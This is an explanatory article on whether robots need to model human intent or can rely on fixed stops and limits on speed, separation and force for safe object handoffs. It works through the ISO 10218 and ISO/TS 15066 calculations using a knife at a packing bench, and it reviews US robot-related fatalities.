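# Do robots need to model human intent, or are fixed override rules enough for safe handoffs?

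## What happens in a handoff, and what is the disagreement about?

A handoff, or handover, is the passing of an object between a person and a robot, in either direction, from the first reach to the giver's release. In *Object Handovers* (2020), a review of the robotics literature, Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues mention robots that give out flyers or serve drinks, and a mechanic under a car who asks for a tool and can barely move to take it. The robot and the person are close together, both are moving, and for a moment both hold the object. The traditional way to protect people from robots is to keep the two apart, which cannot be done for the whole of a handoff. Engineers and researchers disagree about what should replace that separation. Some hold that a correctly programmed stop is enough, whatever the person wants. Others hold that the robot must model what the person is trying to do,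 because nobody can write rules for every situation.

Suppose a worker is standing at a packing bench with a carton in front of her. On the far side of the bench, a robot arm lifts a utility knife out of a tool rack. The last person to use the knife left the blade out. The arm carries the knife across and holds it out, she takes it, and the arm goes back.

### The phases of a handoff

Ortenzi and colleagues divide a handover into two phases. The pre-handover phase covers signalling, grasping and carrying. The physical phase begins when the receiver first touches the object and ends when the giver has let go. A finer division works better for thinking about injuries: approach, reach, shared grip, release and withdrawal. Approach and withdrawal fall just outside the handoff itself, but the worker is within range of the robot's arm during both.

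During the approach, the arm carries the knife toward her and can hit her or pin her hand against the bench. Any robot arm presents these hazards, which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists in its technical manual on industrial robots as "struck-by" and as crushing and trapping hazards. Because the arm is holding a knife, either accident could also cut her. OSHA warns that even small robots, with a payload of 3 kilograms, can have very dangerous applications.

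In the reach, the arm presents the knife while her hand comes out to meet it. Which end faces her matters at least as much as how fast the arm is moving. Ortenzi and colleagues advise pointing the tip away from the person and offering the handle. But the receiver can only grasp what the giver has left free, so if the robot picked the knife up from the rack by its handle, she can only take the blade.

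Then the robot and the person are both holding the object. If the arm keeps moving, it drags her hand along, and if she pulls while the gripper stays closed, her fingers may slide toward the edge. Contact can also be accidental, such as when her sleeve brushes the handle as she reaches for something else. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) requires the robot to let go only after the person has a firm grasp, and to ignore incidental touches.

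Ortenzi and colleagues note that a giver who lets go too early may drop the object, while one who lets go too late increases the forces between the two parties. If a robot releases an open knife too early, the knife falls toward the receiver's thigh or foot, and people tend to grab at falling things. If it releases too late, the receiver is already pulling hard when the gripper opens, and the blade moves in the direction she was pulling.

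As the arm withdraws, it pulls along any glove caught in the gripper. Meanwhile, the worker has turned to the carton with a knife in her hand and is no longer watching the arm.

When she gives the knife back, the hazards are different. The robot could grip her fingers instead of the knife, or pull her along if it retreats before she lets go.

### Rules, overrides and stops

A fixed rule is a response that a designer sets in advance to a measured condition, such as "stop if a person is closer than 1.2 metres". Handoff experiments use such rules too. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the robot opened its gripper when a sensor in its wrist registered a pull of at least 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. If no sufficient pull came, it opened the gripper anyway, 10 seconds after asking the person to take the object. Neither rule involves an estimate of what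 that particular person wants. (The timer would be a poor choice for a knife.)

An override is a command or circuit that takes precedence over the robot's task program. The best-known example is the emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand to override all other robot functions. The EU Machinery Regulation requires it to work at all times and in every operating mode, and to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Resetting the button may permit a restart but must not trigger one.

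A safety sensor or a monitored limit triggers a protective stop automatically. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) gives the example of a presence sensor connected to a safety input on the robot's controller. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a reference vocabulary for industrial software, takes its definition from the robot safety standard ISO 10218, in which the robot stops moving but keeps its program logic so that work can resume. Both kinds of stop are meant to put the machine in a safe state, the condition it should enter when something goes wrong. For an arm, this usually means standing still with the brakes on. The OPC Foundation defines a safe state as one "free of hazards", but an arm standing still with an open knife in its gripper may not meet that definition.

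A serious defence of fixed rules rests mainly on protective stops and on limits to speed and force, which work without any action from the worker. Discussions of robot "overrides" tend to focus on the emergency stop button instead, which makes the case for fixed rules look weaker than it is. ABB describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards, and the EU regulation calls it a backup. This is because the worker must notice that something is wrong, decide to act and reach the button, all while one of her hands is on the knife.

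### Four levels of information about a person

How much does the robot have to go on? It is useful to separate four levels, each harder to obtain than the one before.

1. Presence: someone is within reach of the arm.
2. Motion: where her body is and where it is moving. Her right hand is 40 centimetres from the gripper and coming closer.
3. Next action: she is about to take the knife, as opposed to reaching past it for the tape.
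4. Purpose: what she wants the knife for. She may mean to slit the carton open, or to put the knife away before somebody gets hurt.

A fixed rule can use a person's presence and motion because sensors can measure them. A robot can only infer the person's next action or purpose from cues such as gaze, posture, speech and context, and the resulting estimate is an intent model. The disagreement is about whether a safe handoff requires one.

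It is better for a robot to keep the last two levels, the action and its goal, separate, because it can be right about one and wrong about the other. A person may hold out a hand for a knife in the same way whether they plan to slit a carton or put the knife away. The two levels are easy to merge, as Ortenzi and colleagues do in their account of human cooperation. In that account, partners try to predict the what, when and where of each other's behaviour, and "what" covers both the action and its goal.

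Purpose also affects how precise the handoff must be. Very few grips will do if the receiver means to cut paper with a pair of scissors, while almost any will do if she only means to put them on a table. *Intent-Handover* (2025) describes a robot that infers what the person intends from a spoken instruction and a camera image, predicts how her hand will hold the object, and chooses a grip outside the part she will use. The purpose can also come from the giver. Ortenzi and colleagues distinguish a handover in which the receiver asks for an object from one in which the giver wants something done, as when a chef holds out a spoon so that the sous chef will stir the sauce.

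The line between a rule and a model is less clear than the list suggests. The 3-newton pull is a measurement, but it makes sense as a release signal only because people who pull on an object usually mean to take it. The designer guessed in advance what everybody would do next, and a robot following the rule can't revise that guess for the person at the bench.

### The two positions

The case for fixed rules starts with how injuries happen. A blade cuts when it presses hard enough on skin, and an arm bruises when it hits hard enough. If the robot's arm always halts before it can touch the worker, or can never press harder than her body can bear, it cannot injure her in those ways, whether she wanted the knife, wanted the tape or was not thinking about the robot at all. The same is true for a colleague who walks past and has no intention toward the robot to model.

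Fixed rules are also easier to test. An engineer can measure a distance, a speed, a force or a stopping time and compare it with a limit, but no one can measure an intention this way. OSHA notes that the safety-related parts of a robot's control system face more stringent requirements for design, implementation and testing. A stop that depended on reading the worker's intent correctly would have trouble meeting them. The stop must also work when the task software is wrong. These are reasons to prefer a safety layer, a separate, simple and tested mechanism that can limit or halt the robot whatever its task software decides. In the trade press, EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) states the view bluntly in its title.

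The opposing case is that designers write the rules beforehand, for situations they have foreseen, and people then do something else. The worker might reach for the knife with a roll of tape still in her hand, look away to answer a colleague, or feel the knife slipping and clutch at the blade. The International Organization for Standardization partly concedes this in ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications, where it explains that applications vary too much for all the significant hazards to be listed (ISO, 2025). The standard covers intended use and specified misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator", the company that builds the robot into a working installation.

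Handoffs cause a difficulty that most robot tasks do not. If a rule stops the arm whenever a person is closer than 1.2 metres, the arm can never hand a worker anything. The rule needs an exception, and something has to trigger it. Either the worker gives a signal, such as pressing a pedal, or the robot infers that she wants a knife, which requires an intent model, however crude. A defender of fixed rules can choose the pedal, or replace the distance rule at the workbench with a limit on how hard the arm may push. But a push that is harmless from a padded gripper can injure someone if the gripper is holding an open blade. The defender can add a rule about blades, but a critic will reply that it only covers one more case that somebody happened to think of.

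The two positions are partly compatible, because a robot can have both a reliable stop and an intent model whose predictions help it move more smoothly. The disagreement is over whether the robot needs information about the worker's next action and purpose to keep her from harm, or whether that information only improves the handoff.

### Injury, success and the wanted result

Much of the argument is confused because people use "safe" while answering different questions. Some are asking whether the robot avoided injuring the worker, others whether the knife changed hands, and others whether the outcome was what the worker wanted.

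Whether a handoff is safe, whether it is completed and whether the recipient wanted it are separate questions. An arm that stops half a metre short of her injures nobody but delivers nothing. An arm that presents the knife blade first may complete the handoff but cut her palm. If she pointed at the knife because she wanted the robot to clear it off the bench, an arm that puts it in her hand, handle first, has made a safe and complete handoff that she did not want.

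Researchers differ on what counts as safety in a handoff. Ortenzi and colleagues put the person's physical safety first, but they also include the safe transfer of the object and the safety of the robot. They report that the most popular performance measure is the success rate, which by itself does not explain why or how errors occurred. *R2HandoverSim* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that give objects to people, separately checks whether the robot can find a collision-free path, whether the object arrives near the hand, whether the robot's grip leaves free the region the receiver intends to grasp, and whether the delivery avoids touching the hand. Only the last check is labelled "safe", and because the simulated hand stays in place throughout each trial, it cannot detect harm caused by a person moving unexpectedly.

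The way a safety rate is defined can also leave out injuries. In *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction* (2025), where the robot is the receiver, the safety rate is the share of successful grasps that do not harm the person's hand. If the robot missed the object and pinched a finger, the success rate would fall but the safety rate would not change.

All of this is easier to manage inside a fenced industrial cell. ISO assumes workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people allowed in are working adults. OSHA observes that a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. Neither condition holds for a robot that runs on general-purpose AI, takes spoken requests and plans its own movements in a room full of other people's belongings. Such machines are now leaving the cells, according to the title of Koetsier's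 (2026) article, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards have not kept pace with the technology. ISO 10218-2 does not apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can approach, so it would not cover the knife handoff if it took place at a kitchen counter instead of a packing bench.

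## How do industrial robots protect people without knowing what they want?

Industrial robots protect people in two main ways. A safety system can stop the robot before anyone reaches it, or limit how hard the robot hits or squeezes a person who does. Either way, the robot only needs to measure quantities such as distance, speed and force.

### Guards, interlocks and light curtains

The simplest safeguard is a fence. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the agency's manual for inspectors, lists fixed guards along with alternatives for places where people need to get in. An interlocked guard has a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. A presence-sensing device, such as a laser scanner, safety mat or light curtain, triggers a protective stop when it detects someone entering.

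A light curtain is a row of parallel beams between two posts. It can't hold anybody back, so it has to stand far enough away that the robot stops before a person who has passed through the beams can touch it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C

where K is the person's speed of approach, T is the total time the machine takes to stop, and C allows for how far a hand can get through before the curtain detects it. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the standard fixes K at 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a hand or arm. C, in millimetres, is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With a 30-millimetre curtain and a robot that takes 0.4 seconds to stop, a reaching hand covers 0.80 metres and late detection adds 0.13,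 so the curtain must stand at least 0.93 metres from the hazard.

A light curtain only works if the engineer knows how long the robot takes to stop. She can measure this for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The humanoid may also be walking toward the curtain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore presents its safety distance as a worst-case bound and does not call it certified.

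Restarting needs as much care as stopping. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its path, and the arm struck the worker. According to the *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light industrial arms, the 2025 edition of the robot standard requires a safety-rated interlock on starting and restarting.

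A light curtain responds the same way to anything that interrupts its beams, whether a technician, a visitor or a falling broom. It also rules out a direct handoff, so factories often use a loading station, where the robot puts the object down and withdraws before the person picks it up. This may be the best method for many objects, including knives, but it doesn't help someone who can't reach the station, such as a mechanic lying under a car.

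### Three ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once, and the arm comes to rest without further control.
- Category 1 brakes the arm under control and cuts the power once it has stopped.
- Category 2 also brakes the arm under control, but leaves the power on so that the motors hold it in position.

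A category 0 stop works even if the motor controls have failed, but nothing controls the arm's path as it comes to rest. On Universal Robots arms, the red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, and a light curtain or scanner normally triggers a category 2 stop. If the arm exceeds a safety limit or the system detects a fault, the arm makes a category 1 or 0 stop.

Category 2 is the most useful for a handoff. The motors still have power, so the safety system must keep checking that the arm is not moving, which engineers call monitored standstill. A person can enter the workspace and interact with the robot during monitored standstill, so the packing-bench robot could bring the knife to a set point, stop, and stay under monitoring while the worker takes it. OSHA adds that leaving the power on lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the switching hardware.

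The stop category describes what happens to the arm's motion and power. The integrator also has to decide what the gripper does when its power fails, because a gripper that springs open would drop the knife.

### Why the emergency stop comes last

An emergency stop depends on somebody noticing the danger, which takes time. If a worker needs one second to see the arm coming at her and hit the button, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre before it begins to brake. With a scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm travels only 10 centimetres before braking.

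ISO 10218-2 assigns a default reliability level to each safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from a machine-safety software company, reproduces some of these levels. The protective stop has to meet a higher level than the emergency stop, because a designer who has done the job properly expects people to need the emergency stop rarely. OSHA also rules out "complementary" measures as the main protection against any risk of medium level or higher, and ABB classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure.

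### How reliable a stop has to be

Engineers grade safety functions by performance level (PL), which ISO 13849-1 defines on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest). The default is PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop. All of Universal Robots' safety functions are certified at PL d. Each uses two independent channels that monitor each other, so a single fault cannot disable the function.

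Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, report that the new edition also accepts PL d with a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which makes simpler circuit designs possible. That limit is equivalent to about one dangerous failure in 2.3 million hours, or 260 years, of continuous running.

If an intent model controlled the stop on a robot that makes 60 handoffs an hour, it could make only about one dangerous wrong guess about the worker's intention in 135 million handoffs and still meet this failure rate. The comparison is rough, because engineers calculate such rates for faulty components, not mistaken inferences. But it explains why they prefer to build the stop from parts whose failures they can count.

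The weakest part of a safety chain can limit the performance level (PL) of the whole chain. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a protective stop that combines a robot stop at PL b with a gripper stop at PL c. If both have to work and their individual failure rates are unknown, the combination reaches PL b at most. This could easily happen in a handoff, since the 2025 edition allows PL b for the safety functions of a new class of small, weak robots, called Class I. These robots must have a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. They must be unable to exceed these values even without a safety function limiting them.

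A performance level describes how rarely the mechanism fails, but not whether the engineer chose a suitable distance or force.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

Speed and separation monitoring extends the logic of the light curtain to a robot and a person who are both moving. The safety system keeps measuring the distance between them, and slows or stops the arm before the gap becomes too small for it to halt in time. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, introduced the formula. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets it out as a sum of six distances. Written with speeds and times, it becomes

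Sₚ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's speed toward the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed toward the person. Tᵣ is the system's reaction time, Tₛ is the time the arm takes to stop once it starts braking, and Sₛ is the distance it covers while braking. C is the intrusion allowance, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* describes as a margin for expected human reach. Z combines the measurement uncertainties in the person's position and the robot's position.

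Suppose the worker walks toward the bench at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves toward her at 1.0 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds, and C and Z add up to 0.3 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before braking starts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
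| Robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance and uncertainties | assumed | 0.30 |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.19 |

The calculation includes a factor of one half because an arm that slows evenly from 1.0 metre per second to zero averages 0.5 metres per second. A rule such as "stop if a person is closer than 1.2 metres" comes from this kind of calculation. More than half of the distance comes from the worker's own movement, so a robot with better brakes would still need a good deal of room.

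Engineers can also turn the formula round and ask how fast the arm may move at a given distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the result:

vₘₐₓ = √(vₕ² + (aTᵣ)² − 2a(C − S)) − aTᵣ − vₕ

where S is the current distance, a is the arm's deceleration, and C now stands for all the allowances together. In the example, a is 3.3 metres per second squared. At a distance of 1.19 metres the formula gives 1.0 metre per second, as it should. At 0.8 metres the limit falls to 0.52, and at 0.6 metres to 0.23. At 0.46 metres it reaches zero.

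This arm must therefore not move toward a worker who is within 46 centimetres of it and might be walking closer. Faster computers and better sensors would shrink that zone but not remove it, because every system needs some time to react. A robot that follows the rule always stops before her hand can reach it, so the two can never hold the knife together while the arm is moving.

A person and a robot can hold an object together while the arm is still. ISO/TS 15066, as extracted on the website Certifico, defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any *moving* hazardous part of the robot system. Once the arm is at a monitored standstill, the person may come as close as they like. If the designer wants the arm to keep moving during the shared grip, for example to follow the person's hand, the robot needs limits on force instead. OSHA notes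 that installations commonly combine the two methods, with the arm running fast while nobody is near and then slowing to a speed at which contact would be acceptable.

### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people, as long as the contact does not injure them. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes transient contact, in which the arm hits a hand that is free to recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it traps the hand against something such as the bench. The specification sets limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025*, from the gripper manufacturer Robotiq, lists the quasi-static force limit for hands and fingers as 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object. OSHA reports that designers must prevent or avoid contact with the face, temples and throat.

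The limits draw on research into injury and pain. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German statutory accident insurers, explains that the insurers' research institute first searched the literature for injury data on impact, clamping and pressure. A project with the University of Mainz then mapped people's pain thresholds by pressing a small plunger against the body.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the hand as a spring. When the arm hits it, the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring. That energy is ½μv², where v is the speed at which arm and hand meet and μ is their reduced mass, a combination of the arm's effective mass mᵣ and the hand's mass mₕ:

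μ = mᵣmₕ / (mᵣ + mₕ)

A spring of stiffness k that is pushing back with force F stores energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

v = F / √(μk)

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* attributes the same relation to ISO/TS 15066, written with the two masses separately.

Take an arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kilograms and a hand of 0.6 kilograms, and assume that the hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. (All three values are assumptions for the sake of the example.) The reduced mass is 0.52 kilograms. With a force limit of 140 newtons, the highest permissible speed is

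v = 140 / √(0.52 × 75,000) ≈ 0.71 metres per second

At that speed the arm would compress the hand by just under 2 millimetres.

If the hand is flat against the bench, it can't recoil, so the calculation must use the whole moving mass of the arm. With μ = 4 kilograms, the limit is only 0.26 metres per second. Even that is too fast if the motors keep pushing after the impact, so the robot must also detect the contact and stop. Doubling the arm's mass would barely lower the limit for a free hand, to 0.68 metres per second, but would cut the limit for a trapped hand to 0.18. The designer therefore needs to know whether there is anything behind the hand, as there usually is at a packing bench.

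The calculation is a starting point for the integrator. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures on the finished installation. It also found that the edition keeps the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged in an "informative" annex, which is guidance. Robotiq still considers these limits the industry benchmark. The separation formula has moved into a "normative" annex, which is binding on anyone who claims to meet the standard.

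### Why a force limit does not make a knife safe

The effect of a force on skin depends on the area over which it acts. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the Mainz researchers used a flat metal surface of 1.4 square centimetres with rounded edges. Pressing such an object against a hand hurts well before it causes a wound, so pain is a useful warning threshold for blunt contact.

A force limit that prevents pain from blunt contact may not prevent a cut from a blade. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that a Class I robot pressing with its maximum of 50 newtons on half a square centimetre produces 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the pressure at which pain begins. If 20 millimetres of a rather dull knife edge, a hundredth of a millimetre wide, touches the worker's palm, the contact area is only 0.002 square centimetres. A force of 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple,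 then produces 500 newtons per square centimetre. The arm could therefore cut her with less than a hundredth of the force that the 140-newton limit allows. A blade also cuts more easily when it slides along the skin than when it only presses.

The standards address this by limiting pressure as well as force. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits are particularly important for sharp-edged workpieces and tools. But for an open blade, a pressure limit effectively bans contact, because no useful arm moves gently enough to press a knife edge against someone's hand within the limit. The usual remedies, which Hartmann and colleagues list as rounding edges, enlarging the contact surface and using soft materials, would ruin the knife.

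The designer has to deal with the object itself. She can have the robot carry only knives with retracted blades, cover the edge with a guard built into the gripper, or have the robot stop before it offers the handle, with the blade out of reach. These are all fixed rules that don't depend on what the worker wants the knife for, but each requires the robot to know that it is holding a knife and which end is the handle. A robot that picks up whatever is in the rack may not know this, even if its force limiting works perfectly.

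### What changed in 2025

Until February 2025, an integrator who wanted people and robots to share a space had to combine the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 with a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. The new edition of ISO 10218 includes most of that specification's requirements. It also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in Part 1, which covers the robot itself, that collaboration relates to the application and not to the robot alone. Part 2 defines the application to include the gripper, the workpieces and the task program. ISO illustrates their importance by contrasting a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

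For the packing bench, this means that buying a certified arm does not guarantee a safe handoff. An arm that is acceptable for handing over tissues may be unacceptable for handing over an open knife. OSHA, writing under the older edition, similarly said that two identical robots need separate risk assessments if one stands next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

The new edition is also more explicit about what the safety system must do. Nelson Shea (2025), who led the ISO working group and is an executive at Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, where the 2011 edition required just a few. Universal Robots' own FAQ puts the number at 15, up from 4, presumably because it counts them differently. The functions include monitored standstill and limits on speed, stopping time and stopping distance. The stopping functions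 matter for the separation formula because they give the integrator a guaranteed stopping time to use in it.

Many of these limits are now software settings, which somebody could change by mistake or on purpose. Hartmann and colleagues report that the edition therefore requires a cyber threat assessment and checksums, short codes that reveal whether anyone has altered the settings. They expect the extra measurement and paperwork to raise engineering costs even for simple installations.

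The EU listed both parts as harmonised standards in September 2026, so a machine that follows them is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover. Manufacturers are still updating their certifications. Universal Robots, for example, sells arms certified to the 2011 edition and plans to have the new certification by January 2027.

### Do these rules really contain no model of people?

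Fixed rules still involve several models of people. The separation formula includes a walking speed and a margin for human reach. The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 depend on a "body model" that represents the human body as segments with biomechanical properties. A technician working near a live robot must hold a three-position enabling switch, which allows motion only in its middle position. The robot stops if she lets go in surprise or clenches her hand in panic, because the switch's designers knew that frightened people do either.

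Most of the modelling takes place in the risk assessment, which an integrator must complete before the robot goes into service. In the procedure OSHA describes, a team first defines the intended use, including reasonably expected misuse, and then lists every task that brings a person near the robot, even walking past it or changing a lamp above it. For each task, the team identifies the hazards and estimates how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and how well they could sense and avoid the danger. The resulting risk level determines which protective measures are acceptable and how reliable they must be.

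A team would probably rate the risk of the knife handoff as high, because a cut to the palm or wrist could be serious, the worker faces the hazard many times a shift, and she has little chance of avoiding a blade she is reaching toward. The procedure would then require the team to change the design or add a safeguard, rather than rely mainly on warning signs or training.

The team also has to consider why people do things. Someone who climbs over a barrier usually has a reason, such as a jammed part or a production target. IBF Solutions gives a small example from the new edition, which requires a separate "normal stop" function for occasions such as the end of a shift, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop instead. Somebody noticed that habit, worked out what people wanted, and gave them a more suitable control. Hartmann and colleagues found that the list of tasks to consider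 in Part 2 has grown from 10 to 22, and that Part 1 now also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Fixed rules contain a model of people, although the robot itself has no model of intent. Designers build a single model for everybody beforehand, and they mostly plan for the worst case. The robot does not have to work out whether the worker is coming for the knife, because it stops in time even if she walks straight at it.

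Planning for the worst case slows production. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* reports that integrators typically set one constant robot speed, low enough for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace, and that this lengthens every work cycle. In the force example, the arm would run at 0.26 metres per second all day because a hand might at some point be flat on the bench.

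The worst case is also partly a convention. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the usual form of separation monitoring assumes the person keeps approaching at a constant speed while the robot brakes. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the example robot needs to stop, which is more than the whole separation distance. Designers can also assume a lower speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second, based on the size of its workspace, and arrives at a separation of 0.35 metres. At 1.6 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, the separation would have been 0.53 metres. The lower speed may well have been reasonable for people working at a table, but choosing it was a judgement about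 how people behave.

If the robot measures a worker's speed instead of assuming it, it relies on a forecast of how she will move. When she is standing still, the example distance shrinks from 1.19 metres to 0.55 because the calculation no longer includes her movement. The arm may then come much closer, on the assumption that she will not lunge forward in the next 0.4 seconds. This forecast is far simpler than an intent model, but it can be wrong in the same way.

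These assumptions hold best in the industrial workplaces the standard was written for. An experienced integrator can foresee a good deal of what trained adults will do at a packing bench, but much less of what will happen in a kitchen with a toddler.

Worst-case planning also needs a response that is safe whatever the person does. While the arm is approaching with an ordinary blunt object, stopping is usually safe, so the robot can ignore the worker's intentions. But when the robot and the worker are both gripping the object, there may be no such response. Standing still with the gripper closed is right if the worker does not yet have a firm hold on the knife, but wrong if she does and is pulling, so the robot needs some way to tell the two cases apart.

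## What do injury records show about fixed safeguards?

Injury records support the long-standing practices of putting barriers around industrial robots and cutting the power before anyone goes inside. They are much less useful for judging handoffs, because none of the main studies counts handoffs separately. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where researchers have examined deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims.

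### Deaths from 1992 to 2017

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved.

In 32 of the 41 cases (78%), the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The specific job is known for 17 of them, and 12 of those 17 were unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs are often short, and someone who expects to be inside the fence for a minute is strongly tempted to leave the power on.

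Layne regards 41 as an undercount, because the search used a limited set of words and some descriptions were too brief to classify. The maintenance figure is also a minimum. Descriptions from the second half of the period mention maintenance more often than those from the first half (73% against 42%), but they are also generally more detailed.

The number of deaths hardly changed, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the last 13. Over roughly the same period, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, though these figures are not enough to calculate it. Robots also account for a tiny share of deaths at work. The US National Safety Council reports that 5,190 people died of work injuries in 2021 alone.

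Deaths have continued since Layne's data ended. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include a worker caught in a robotic palletiser in 2021 and another crushed by a spot-welding robot in 2022. The list also includes an employee who died of natural causes, so researchers have to read the cases rather than just count them.

### Three deaths, step by step

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch castings. A five-storey automated system normally did this, using one-ton carts with mechanical arms. The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983) reports testimony that the system had been giving apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, so someone had asked Williams to go up. While he was on the rack, a cart's arm hit him in the head and killed him. The machine kept working,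 and according to Layne, nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* recounts that Williams's family claimed the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton, the manufacturer, argued in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) that Ford had promised to keep employees out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. A jury awarded the family $10 million, and Litton settled for less. Both claims may be true, since there was a way to shut the system down but nobody used it, and the carts could not detect a person in their way.

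An intent model would have helped Williams only if the carts could detect him, and in that case a simple rule to stop would have been enough, regardless of why he was there.

In July 1984, a die-casting operator in Michigan died after a robot pinned him against a steel pole. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin reconstructed the accident for NIOSH in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986). In a 27-step cycle lasting about a minute, the robot took a casting out of one machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a press. A safety rail with an interlocked gate closed off part of the robot's working area, but there were gaps of 81 and 48 centimetres between the rail and the machines.

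The operator was 34 and had 15 years' experience. At about one o'clock he went in over the rail, through it or through a gap. He had an air hose with him, and several co-workers thought he was clearing scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against the pole, which the company had installed to restrain the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled, but its program kept driving it forward, so it kept pressing against his chest. The man at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Co-workers tried several times to move the robot with its handheld controller before the director of manufacturing freed the operator with a controller from another robot. The operator died five days later.

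The worker seems never to have opened the gate, so its interlock probably did not fail. The barrier was incomplete, and he went around or over it. The pole that created the trap was also meant as a safeguard. He had finished a week of robot training about three weeks earlier. The US Centers for Disease Control's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) also reports that colleagues had warned him about going inside while the robot was running. Afterwards, the company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence.

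The robot should have stopped for him, as for anyone else inside the rail, even if an intent model might have worked out that he was cleaning the floor. Sanderson and colleagues mention that one American manufacturer had already developed a robot that reversed when it met an unexpected obstruction, which is another remedy that requires no knowledge of people.

The third death is a better case for intent models. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State. In 2015 the forklift detected something in its path and sounded its alarm, and a 45-year-old dock coordinator went to deal with it. Investigators believe a piece of plastic had stuck to the forks, and he bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull it off, outside the area the sensor covered. Once the plastic was gone,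 the forklift started again, and the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

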